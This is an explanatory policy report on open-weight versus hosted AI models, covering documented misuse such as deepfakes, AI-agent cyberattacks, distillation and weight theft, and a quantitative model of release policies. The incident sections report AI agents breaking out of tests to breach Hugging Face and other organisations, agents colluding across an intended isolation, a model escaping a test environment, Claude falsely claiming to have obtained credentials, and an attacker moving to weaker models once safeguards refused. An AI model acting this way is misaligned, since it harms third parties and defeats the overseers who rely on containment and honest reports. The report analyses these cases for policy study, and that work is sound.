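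Those gains differ from company to company. NVIDIA sells more chips when more people run models. A cloud company can rent out the servers, and a newcomer can use free weights to win developers from an established rival. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 has a separate agreement for large hosting businesses, so the company can give the model to most users and still charge the firms best able to pay. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi suggests two further explanations for China's open models: their developers may save money by training on the answers of closed models, and the state may subsidise them, though he stresses that outsiders can't tell how much. Law can add another incentive, as the European Union's AI Act exempts "open-source" models from some duties, without making clear which models qualify, according to Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) in *Modeling the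 Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*.

Commercial interest also affects the public debate. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies, including NVIDIA, Meta and Microsoft, signed an open letter defending open weights, and OpenAI and Google signed that weekend. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic as the only major AI company that had not signed. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, and signing does not commit them to publishing anything.

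A model that Alibaba publishes to sell cloud services is as useful to a clinic as one it publishes out of generosity. But the motive can affect whether a company keeps publishing models, because one that releases weights to catch up with its rivals may stop once it has caught up. Governments and charities that want open models to remain available may eventually have to pay for some of them.

### If developers opened only older models

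A developer could keep its best model hosted and publish one that is a year or two behind. Much private use would continue, since most downloads are already of small models well below the frontier. A clinic may not need the best model to summarise its notes, though it might for help with difficult diagnoses. Much adaptation would continue too, because small models are the cheapest to fine-tune, but people adapting models to a language that older models handle badly would have to wait longer for a good starting point.

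Prices would stay low for tasks that an older model can do well. Many of the closed models in Nagle and Yue's calculation were far from the best of their time, which is why cheaper open models could beat them. But if open releases were delayed long enough, fewer open models would outperform the closed ones people use, and the possible savings would shrink. Buyers who want the newest abilities would have no competing hosts to choose from.

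Researchers could still repeat experiments on the older models and study how they work inside. They would learn less about dangers that appear only in more capable models, such as the ability to recognise that someone is testing them. To study those dangers, supervised access to the hosted frontier model would be more useful than the weights of another older model.

An older open model would also be a useful backup during a suspension like Fable 5's. It would do much less to limit the concentration of power. If the newest models give a company or a government a large advantage in science, business or war, people with last year's weights would still depend on whoever controls this year's. A hospital defending its network with an older model would also be at a disadvantage if attackers had the newer one. Cyber defence is the area where supporters of open weights most often argue that a delay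 could do harm.

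## What harms have been traced to hosted and to open models?

Investigators have traced harm to downloaded models, hosted models and models that only their developer was using. These cases show what can go wrong with each, but they are poor evidence of how often it does, because a provider can search its logs for misuse of a hosted model, while the developer has no record of how people use a downloaded one. In many cyberattacks, investigators know which model the attackers used but not whose computers ran it, so they can't tell whether open weights made a difference.

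### Sexual images

The harm most clearly tied to open weights is sexual images of real people made without their consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 image generators that users had fine-tuned to depict one particular person and shared on Hugging Face or Civitai, a site for image models. These generators had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% depicted women, from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many listings signalled a sexual purpose.

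Nobody could have made or shared these files without the weights of the original generators, so any harm the files caused can clearly be traced to the release of those weights. The number of victims is much less certain, because someone who downloads a file may make thousands of images or none, and some users presumably wanted harmless pictures of a film star.

In *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and works to get it removed, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The foundation warned that offenders could download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody would detect them. It has since reported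 a rise in AI-generated abuse videos, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025. Analysts usually can't tell from a finished video which model made it, so these totals can't be divided between open and hosted models.

Hosted generators can cause the same harm on a large scale. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's hosted model Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its broad definition included people in swimwear. xAI then restricted the feature for all users, but people had already made and posted the images.

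### The DeepSeek attacks in 14 countries

On 29 October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China, had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the group mainly used a DeepSeek model, which it ran through ARTEX, a free program written for legitimate security testing. ARTEX gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents.

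CrowdStrike traced the activity to a single ARTEX controller and recovered transcripts in which a human operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese. One of its executives said that ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with at most 40 for a person typing. CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, but that count includes intrusions in which it had only moderate confidence. In its own report, CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers went on to work inside the networks of nine organisations.

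It is unclear whether Vapor Panda ran the DeepSeek weights itself or used a hosted service, though hosted access seems more likely. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes a second model in the campaign, which CrowdStrike could not identify, as "commercial", and National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) refers to "commercially available" models. ARTEX has no model of its own. According to an FBI alert of 13 November, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), it connects to outside providers, and attackers like DeepSeek's Flash models partly because they cost little.

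None of this proves how the group accessed the model. DeepSeek's models are commercially available and downloadable, and a private server can accept requests in the same format as a hosted service. Bloomberg's reporters Ding and Anderson mention the campaign soon after explaining that hackers like open weights because they can run them locally. That is a plausible motive, but it doesn't show that this group ran the model locally.

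If Vapor Panda used DeepSeek's own service, the hosted safeguards failed. If it ran the weights itself, those safeguards never applied. Open weights could have mattered even in the first case, because a ban from the service would not have cut the group off from the model.

### Other attacks with open models

Check Point, another security company, found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left the databases exposed. DeepSeek's Flash models appeared most often, according to IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026). Three installations also had American models. On one of these, safeguards stopped Anthropic's hosted model Opus 5.5 from helping, and the operator switched to more permissive Chinese models.

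The databases also show that attackers can gain little from a lot of activity. In one campaign, two ARTEX systems spent about two weeks attacking ten sites that distribute unofficial iPhone apps. The agents stole more than 300 certificates for signing apps, but only three suited the attacker's purpose, according to Spider's Web's *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026). In another, agents sent over 400,000 messages while trying to steal cryptocurrency and earned nothing, sometimes because they mistook a server's routine reply for a successful theft. A third campaign did more damage. Agents collected more than 190,000 logins for a mobile game, and Check Point estimated from a sample that about 6,000 still worked.

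Check Point estimated that using the models in the iPhone campaign cost $700 to $1,500 for about 36 billion tokens, or two to four cents per million. This suggests that the attacker paid for hosted access to DeepSeek and Kimi models, though an investigator could also estimate a price for tokens generated on a private machine.

Some attackers gain little from using a model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a Chinese hacker's operation because his AI agent had misconfigured a file server and exposed everything on it. The agent, which ran mainly on DeepSeek, chose targets, downloaded known attack code and tried to use it without further instructions. None of these attacks succeeded. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and broke into three, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks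 on vulnerable servers* (2026). A list of incidents involving DeepSeek would include this case, but the known break-ins don't show that DeepSeek added to the harm.

Other cases involve several models. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026) reports that the attackers who stole data from South Korean financial institutions in 2026 relied mainly on DeepSeek but also ran Grok and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The FBI says that attacks on these institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign against government systems in Asia that used a DeepSeek model to plan and Claude Code to carry out commands. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and can connect to other companies' models, so its use in an attack doesn't prove that the attackers used a Claude model.

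Evidence that attackers run models on their own hardware is rare. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky had used or experimented with local language models. Software that calls a model on an outside host is much easier to find. The malicious program LameHug, for example, requested commands from a model on Hugging Face and ran them on the victim's computer, according to Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)*.

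### Misuse of hosted models

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the best-known case of misuse of a hosted model in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few key decisions.

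Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days working out its extent. It banned accounts as it identified them and notified victims and the authorities. But the group had already broken into a small number of the organisations, so detection came too late to prevent the first thefts.

Outsiders struggled to check this account. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that these reports normally contain, such as addresses and file signatures. Anthropic noted that Claude had sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The 80% to 90% figure therefore measures how much of the work the group handed to Claude, and is weak evidence of how much better the attacks went as a result.

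In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The disclosure is evidence of suspicious use, but it doesn't show that anyone built a weapon or came close to building one. The accounts had already been active when Anthropic banned them.

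Providers don't find all the misuse themselves. In *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign*, Genians describes an attack it detected in July 2025. The attackers impersonated a South Korean defence institution and used ChatGPT to produce images of military identity cards. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a small company that sold hacking tools consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. Researchers learned of this from thousands of screenshots on a public shared drive. The article also reports that another group used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems.

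Attackers can also use somebody else's account. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, decoy servers that Amazon runs to attract hackers captured records from ARTEX agents that were stealing API keys, the passwords that software uses to reach hosted models. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* explains that the attackers used the stolen keys to pay for the model that searched for more keys. The provider's records then point to the victim, but a sudden jump in use can still reveal the theft. CrowdStrike observed one campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to a model in two minutes.

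In November 2025, the security company Sysdig watched an intruder gain full control of a company's Amazon cloud account in about eight minutes. The intruder checked that the company was not logging model requests, then used the account to call several Claude models and the open models DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. @IT's *Amazon S3侵害から「わずか8分」* (2026) reports that the intruder also started a costly GPU server at the victim's expense. A thief with such a server could run downloaded weights without buying hardware.

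### The Hugging Face break-in

A model can cause harm before any customer uses it. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. Although OpenAI controlled the machines running the test, it did not conclude until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). It then moved to contain them.

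METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face used open-weight models in its own investigation.

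Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a malicious software package from one model had run on 15 systems.

Identity checks and account bans could not have prevented any of this, because no customer was involved. Keeping a model from the public therefore doesn't remove the risks of internal use. Publishing the weights doesn't either, because a careful developer tests a model before release and other people test it afterwards. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. Whoever runs such a test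 needs to keep the model away from real systems and notice quickly if it reaches them.

### Why case counts cannot rank the channels

The public record contains only the misuse that somebody noticed, connected to a model and chose to report:

Reported cases = actual cases × chance that a case is reported

The chance that a case of misuse becomes public differs greatly between hosted and open models. Suppose that hosted models are involved in 100 cases a year and privately run copies of open models in 400. If 30% of the hosted cases become public but only 2% of the open ones do, the record will contain 30 hosted cases and 8 open ones. Hosted models will then appear to cause nearly four times as much misuse, when they actually cause a quarter as much. But if 10% of the open cases become public, the same 8 reports imply only 80 actual cases, and hosted misuse is more common. We therefore can't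 tell from the record which channel leads to more misuse unless we also know how likely cases in each are to be reported.

Reporting also varies among providers. Anthropic publishes accounts of misuse that damage its reputation, and a company that looks less carefully or says nothing will seem to have fewer problems. Most public information about attackers' use of DeepSeek comes from security companies, which discovered it from the outside. These companies sell protection against such attacks, so they have an interest in publicising them, but the transcripts and databases they recovered are still good evidence.

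Outsiders mostly catch careless attackers. Check Point and Unit 42 learned so much because hackers had left their servers exposed. A competent group that runs a model on a private network may never appear in such research. Even the exposed systems far outnumber the campaigns that anyone has described. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 machines with a publicly visible ARTEX console. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026) reports that 155 of them also ran other software that Censys classes as a threat. Some of the rest may belong to legitimate security testers.

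The same bias can affect a developer's planning. Zhang points out that the standard catalogues of attackers' methods are based on observed behaviour. A developer that relies on them will prepare best for misuse that leaves visible traces.

Even a complete count of harms would not be enough to compare the channels. A channel with a hundred times as many users will probably have more misuse even if each user is less likely to cause harm, and one successful biological attack could do more damage than thousands of failed attempts to steal cryptocurrency. The count also wouldn't show marginal risk. Vapor Panda had been attacking governments and companies since 2021, before CrowdStrike saw it use AI in this way, so only part of the harm from its latest campaign is due to DeepSeek.

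### Evidence that would help

Forensic investigators could determine how an attacker accessed a model in many cases. When they recover the attacker's machine, its settings may show where the agent sent its requests. The address may belong to DeepSeek, to another company that hosts DeepSeek's model, or to a computer that the attacker controls. Model weights on the disk and invoices for hosted access are further evidence. Security companies could include the means of access in every report, alongside the name of the model. The provider could then check its logs for the same requests, if it kept them and was willing to help.

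Surveys of criminal forums would cover some people whom forensic investigators never catch. Researchers could record each month which models users recommend, which altered versions they sell and whether they run the models themselves. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, told Bloomberg that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek for its low cost and weak safeguards. The company said it had not yet recorded an attack using Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for them. Regular surveys could show whether hackers' choice of models changes as hardware and hosting become cheaper. But sellers exaggerate, and the most capable groups have little reason to discuss their tools.

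Researchers could also compare harm before and after a release. Suppose complaints about fake nude images rise from 200 to 500 a month after a developer publishes an image generator, while complaints about other online harassment rise by half. If complaints about fake images had followed the general trend, they would have risen to 300 a month, so the release might account for the other 200. The comparison is fair only if nothing else, such as a new reporting service or a rival generator, affected complaints about fake images in particular.

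Recent figures on cyberattacks don't show how much open weights contributed. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month was over. TeamT5 says that Chinese state-linked groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. But ARTEX had appeared only in late July, models were improving, and security companies had begun to look for these attacks, all of which could have contributed to the increases.

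A better opportunity may come from developers that have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models. Researchers could watch whether attackers stay with older downloads, move to DeepSeek or pay for hosted access. Because the older weights will remain available, this would measure what attackers gain from newer open models, not what would happen if there were no open models.

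## Whom does withholding a model delay?

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get what it offers. If a company keeps its weights private, a well-funded hacking group may use a rival's model, train a copy on the hosted model's answers, buy access through a reseller or steal the weights. A government may build its own model. A hospital's security team will do few of these things, and its rules may forbid foreign models. Commey argues that withholding can therefore delay defenders longer than it delays the skilled attackers the developer wanted to stop.

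The blogger Scott Alexander quotes a popular version of the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*: "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". Anthropic argued similarly in June against the order that made it suspend Claude Fable 5, saying that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the same capability. The Next Web concludes that restricting one kind of model takes the capability away only from people who follow the rules.

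Withholding a model can also delay people who would break the rules, because many of them have no good substitute either. A teenager who wants to get into his school's computers will not train a copy of Claude, and he may give up if the hosted models refuse to help. Even a skilled group loses something if its substitute arrives a year later or can do only half the job. The value of withholding depends on how long each group would need to get a substitute good enough for its task. Commey points out that a model may be good enough for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion.

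### The routes to a substitute

A rival's open model is usually the easiest substitute to get, because people can use it without committing a crime or doing research. After DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 and six smaller versions in January 2025, American companies could no longer keep that level of ability from people by withholding their own models. But some people who can download a model lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running Kimi K3, according to Commey, far more than the minimum needed to fit the model in memory.

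Distillation, training one model on another's answers, is a common and legitimate way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models. A rival can also do it without permission, by sending many requests to a hosted model and training on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. All three campaigns concentrated on Claude's strongest abilities, such as programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

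Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. A limit on each account would therefore have stopped very little. Anthropic instead looks for similar requests arriving from many accounts at once, and it shares what it finds with other developers and cloud companies.

Anthropic says it traced the requests to the three companies with high confidence, in some cases to particular employees, but it published only a summary of its evidence. None of the companies had responded when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic competes with all three and uses the episode to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds the complaint hard to understand coming from an industry that has faced lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books. That is a fair point about consistency,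 but it doesn't affect whether distillation gives a rival a useful substitute.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copied answers improved the rivals' models. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens, about 3% of what O'Brien and colleagues used to train much smaller models. So a company that distils Claude presumably still needs to start with a good model of its own. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a July post for Anthropic that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, but not level with them, though he gave no measurements. If he is right, distillation shortens the delay that withholding causes but doesn't eliminate it.

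Outsiders can distill a model only if they can query it, so hosting a model exposes it to copying, while using it only internally does not. The copy may also spread far beyond the company that made it. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish weights, so people who could never have distilled a model themselves can download the result. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the American government has considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distillation.

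Resellers give people access to a hosted model that its provider would not sell to them. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, so the accused companies bought access from resellers who run large networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. The buyer gets the real frontier model, but the provider's filters still apply. Resold access is therefore a good substitute for someone whose requests look innocent, such as a company collecting answers for training, but not for someone who needs help that the filters block.

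Someone who steals a model's weights gets an exact copy without the provider's filters or logs. Commey lists theft among the routes but doesn't estimate how often or how quickly it happens. The 2023 leak of LLaMA is weak evidence on either, because Meta had already given copies to outside researchers, and breaking into a company that gives copies to nobody should be much harder. Under its safety policy, Anthropic is to strengthen security around a model once it reaches a set capability threshold. Security matters more as companies hold back better models. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...*, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI warned in November 2026 that the companies were struggling to control unreleased models more powerful than those on sale. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make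 it safe". The spokesperson was talking about models that mislead their testers, but the point also applies to theft, since withholding a model from the public doesn't delay someone who has stolen it.

Unlike most other restrictions, better security for a model's weights slows down attackers but hinders defenders little, because honest defenders wouldn't steal the weights.

Only governments and large companies can build a frontier model themselves. Amodei considers the greatest danger to be a model that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services. He says that publishing or withholding weights doesn't affect this danger. To prevent it, he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. Commey says that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

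### How far open models are behind

Researchers estimate the lag by finding the most recent closed model that the best open model can match. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. In May 2026 it reported that open models had been four months behind closed ones on average since January. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

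For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and looked for the last date on which no closed model had been clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. If the open model beat an older leading closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch AI counted the open model as having caught up.

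This rule is generous, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model has to have the higher score outright. For example, Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, but Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind under the stricter rule. Epoch AI also warns that both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

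In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models lag the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, which range from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that usually take an expert with ten years' experience. On these tasks, Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models released four months earlier.

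The longer figure comes from simulated computer networks, where a model has to carry out an entire attack without help. AISI estimated that one 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, was five months behind on the separate tasks. But on the simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models.

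By Epoch AI's measure, the gap has grown slightly from the three-month average it had found for January 2023 to October 2025, while by AISI's it has shrunk. This may be partly because AISI counts back from the day an open model comes out, while Epoch AI averages over every day, including long waits between open releases. The lag also varies by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reading photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. A difference of a month or two between such figures is too small to show a trend.

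### Why a lag on tests is not a lag in harm

The figures show how quickly open models caught up in the past, but catching up may take longer next time. AISI says Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. If the lag is again four to seven months, an open model would match them between August and November 2026. But AISI warns that its results can't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

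Two models with similar scores may also differ on a step that an attack depends on. In the 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If the valuable data is at step 32, an attacker who has no help and cannot do step 12 himself gains nothing from the first eleven steps. If he can do step 12 and then hand the work back to the model, the difference between the models may hardly matter. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the step or because it lost track of a long task.

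For some attackers, the weaker open model is the better tool. Someone who can't get past the safeguards on Opus 4.6 can't use its abilities until an equally capable open model appears. Open models can also be cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can choose among thousands of poorly defended targets might reasonably prefer 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro to one with Opus.

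AISI's networks had no defenders watching them, and its tests covered only hacking, so they do not measure how far open models lag in helping someone produce a biological weapon. Commey also separates three periods that people easily confuse: the time until an open model matches a closed one, the time until a particular group can use it, and the time until that group has a working attack or defence. The published lags measure only the first.

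Alexander estimates that open models lag closed ones by about six months, and thinks this should give enough warning of some dangers. If developers learn to control their closed models but open ones turn out to be dangerous, he argues, people will have half a year to prepare with the help of the closed models. This works only if developers tell people what their newest models can do and those people act on it. He is less optimistic about misuse by people, which he expects governments to act on only after the first serious incident.

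### Commey's model

Commey's mathematical model of July 2026 estimates the delay for each group separately. It compares four policies that a developer might choose for a finished model:

- controlled access, through hosting or a gate;
- a defender-first window, in which chosen defenders get the model early and the public gets it later;
- immediate release of the weights with safeguards such as trained refusals, which skilled users can remove;
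- immediate release with minimal restrictions.

Three groups may use the model: skilled adversaries, who can look for substitutes; opportunists, who misuse whatever is easy to get; and defenders, who are spread over many organisations, some with little money.

Under controlled access, skilled adversaries and defenders each get a substitute after a random time. Commey assumes that this time follows an exponential distribution, so the chance of getting a substitute in the next week is the same however long the group has already waited. At a rate of *λ* (lambda) per year, the average wait is 1/*λ* years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for skilled adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. At those rates, defenders would still get a substitute first about 42% of the time.

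If a group has several independent routes, their rates add up. Suppose a skilled group's annual rate of 0.95 consists of 0.50 for a rival's open model, 0.25 for distillation and 0.20 for theft. Perfect security would eliminate theft and lengthen the average wait from just under 13 months to 16. This delay is useful but modest, because the group still has the other two routes.

Let *q* be the amount that the capability adds to what a group can do. Without a release, the group has a substitute after *t* years with probability 1 − *e*^(−*λt*), so its expected capability is *q*(1 − *e*^(−*λt*)). If the developer publishes the weights, and the group can use them at once, its capability is *q*. The release therefore adds:

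*q* − *q*(1 − *e*^(−*λt*)) = *qe*^(−*λt*)

| Time since the decision | Added for skilled adversaries (*λ* = 0.95) | Added for defenders (*λ* = 0.70) | Added for opportunists (*λ* near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62*q* | 0.70*q* | nearly *q* |
| 1 year | 0.39*q* | 0.50*q* | nearly *q* |
| 2 years | 0.15*q* | 0.25*q* | nearly *q* |

After a year, release has added more for defenders than for skilled adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. But it has added most for opportunists, almost none of whom would have found one. Suppose that each unit of capability does as much good in defenders' hands as it does harm in skilled adversaries' hands. Release then has a net benefit of 0.11*q* before we count the opportunists. Since opportunists gain nearly all of *q*, they would cancel that benefit if, as a group, they did only about 11% as much harm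 per unit of capability as skilled adversaries.

The lead also depends on how useful the capability is to each side. The table uses the same *q* for everyone, but Commey's baseline sets it at 1.10 for skilled adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, release adds 0.43 for the adversaries and 0.47 for the defenders after a year, but it adds more for the adversaries during roughly the first seven months. If defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do, the argument reverses. In one of Commey's examples, with rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82*q* for adversaries and 0.22*q* for defenders after a year.

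Commey's model treats each group's search for access as independent. That assumption fits theft and distillation, but not the easiest route, which is to download comparable weights that a rival has published. Attackers, defenders and opportunists can all do that on the same day. So the claim that withholding mainly delays defenders depends on attackers having routes that defenders lack. Stolen weights would certainly be one, and foreign models might be another if defenders' rules forbid them. Commey's rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real rates for attackers or defenders.

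### When open release overtakes control

To compare policies, Commey adds up harms and benefits over time and gives less weight to later ones. At the baseline discount rate, *ρ* (rho), of 0.35 a year, a harm or benefit a year from now counts about 30% less than the same one today.

Let *H* be the total harm, weighted in this way, that skilled adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day. Withholding the model prevents only the harm they would have done before finding a substitute. If waiting times are exponential, this harm is a share *ρ*/(*λ* + *ρ*) of *H*, where *λ* is the rate at which the adversaries find a substitute. At the baseline, the share is 0.35/1.30, or 27%.

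Let *B* be everything else that open release would change. It includes the extra benefits to ordinary users and the gains to defenders, minus the harm from opportunists and the expected loss from copies that nobody can recall. In the simpler version of Commey's model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, open release is better when *B* is greater than the harm that withholding would prevent:

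*B* > *H* × *ρ*/(*λ* + *ρ*)

If *B* is positive but smaller than *H*, we can solve this for the rate at which open release overtakes control:

*λ** = *ρ*(*H*/*B* − 1)

Suppose *H* is 100. If *B* is 40, the threshold is 0.53, so open release is better whenever skilled adversaries would need less than about 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. If *B* is 20, the threshold is 1.4, and open release is better only if they would need less than about eight and a half months. At Commey's baseline rate of 0.95, the developer should publish if *B* is 40 and withhold if it is 20.

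Sometimes there is no threshold. If *B* is zero or negative, perhaps because opportunists would do great damage, controlled access is better no matter how quickly skilled adversaries find substitutes. The main answer to the slogan about outlaws is therefore that withholding a model is still right if it prevents enough casual misuse, even if every serious attacker already has an equally good one. If *B* is at least as large as *H*, open release is better even if skilled adversaries would never have found a substitute.

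The calculation keeps *B* fixed while the adversaries' rate changes. This is reasonable if adversaries become faster because their spies improve. But if they become faster because a rival has published its weights, *B* will also shrink, since ordinary users and defenders can get most of the same benefits from the rival's model. The threshold may then rise along with the adversaries' rate, so faster substitution would not necessarily favour release.

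### The 2,048-point simulation

In the full version of the model, harm grows more than proportionally with attackers' lead over defenders, and defence improves when many independent organisations take part. Commey calculated the result at the baseline values and then for 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, spread evenly over ranges that seemed plausible. The inputs included how quickly each side finds substitutes, the harm from opportunists and the harm from weights that cannot be withdrawn after release.

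| Policy | Score at the baseline (higher is better) | Share of the 2,048 combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years narrowly ranks first, but safeguarded open weights rank first in the most combinations. The two are often close, and in 118 of the 642 combinations where the window ranks first, it leads by less than 0.01.

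Each percentage is the share of the combinations Commey chose to test in which a policy was best. The 43.6% for safeguarded open weights is therefore not the probability that this policy is right for a real model, and the shares change with the ranges tested. Controlled access is best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges, but in 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. The share for minimally restricted weights rises from 0.5% with the narrower ranges to 10.6% with the wider ones.

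The results are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access is best in 25.3% of combinations when adversaries' substitution rate is in its slowest quarter and in 12.9% when it is in its fastest, as expected from the argument about delay. The harm from opportunists has a larger effect. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when that harm is in its lowest quarter and in 38.2% when it is in its highest. The assumed benefits of openness also matter more than the speed of substitution. Controlled access is best in 31.5% of combinations when those benefits are small and in 6.5% when they are large.

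Commey's assumptions about benefits favor open release. The baseline gives ordinary users a yearly benefit of 0.08 under controlled access, 0.17 during a defender-first window, 0.34 from safeguarded open weights and 0.40 from minimally restricted ones. The simulation varies the size of the differences between these options but never their order, and Commey calls this fixed order the most consequential structural assumption in the model. If cheap hosting and supervised research access could provide most of the benefits of open weights, controlled access would likely win more often.

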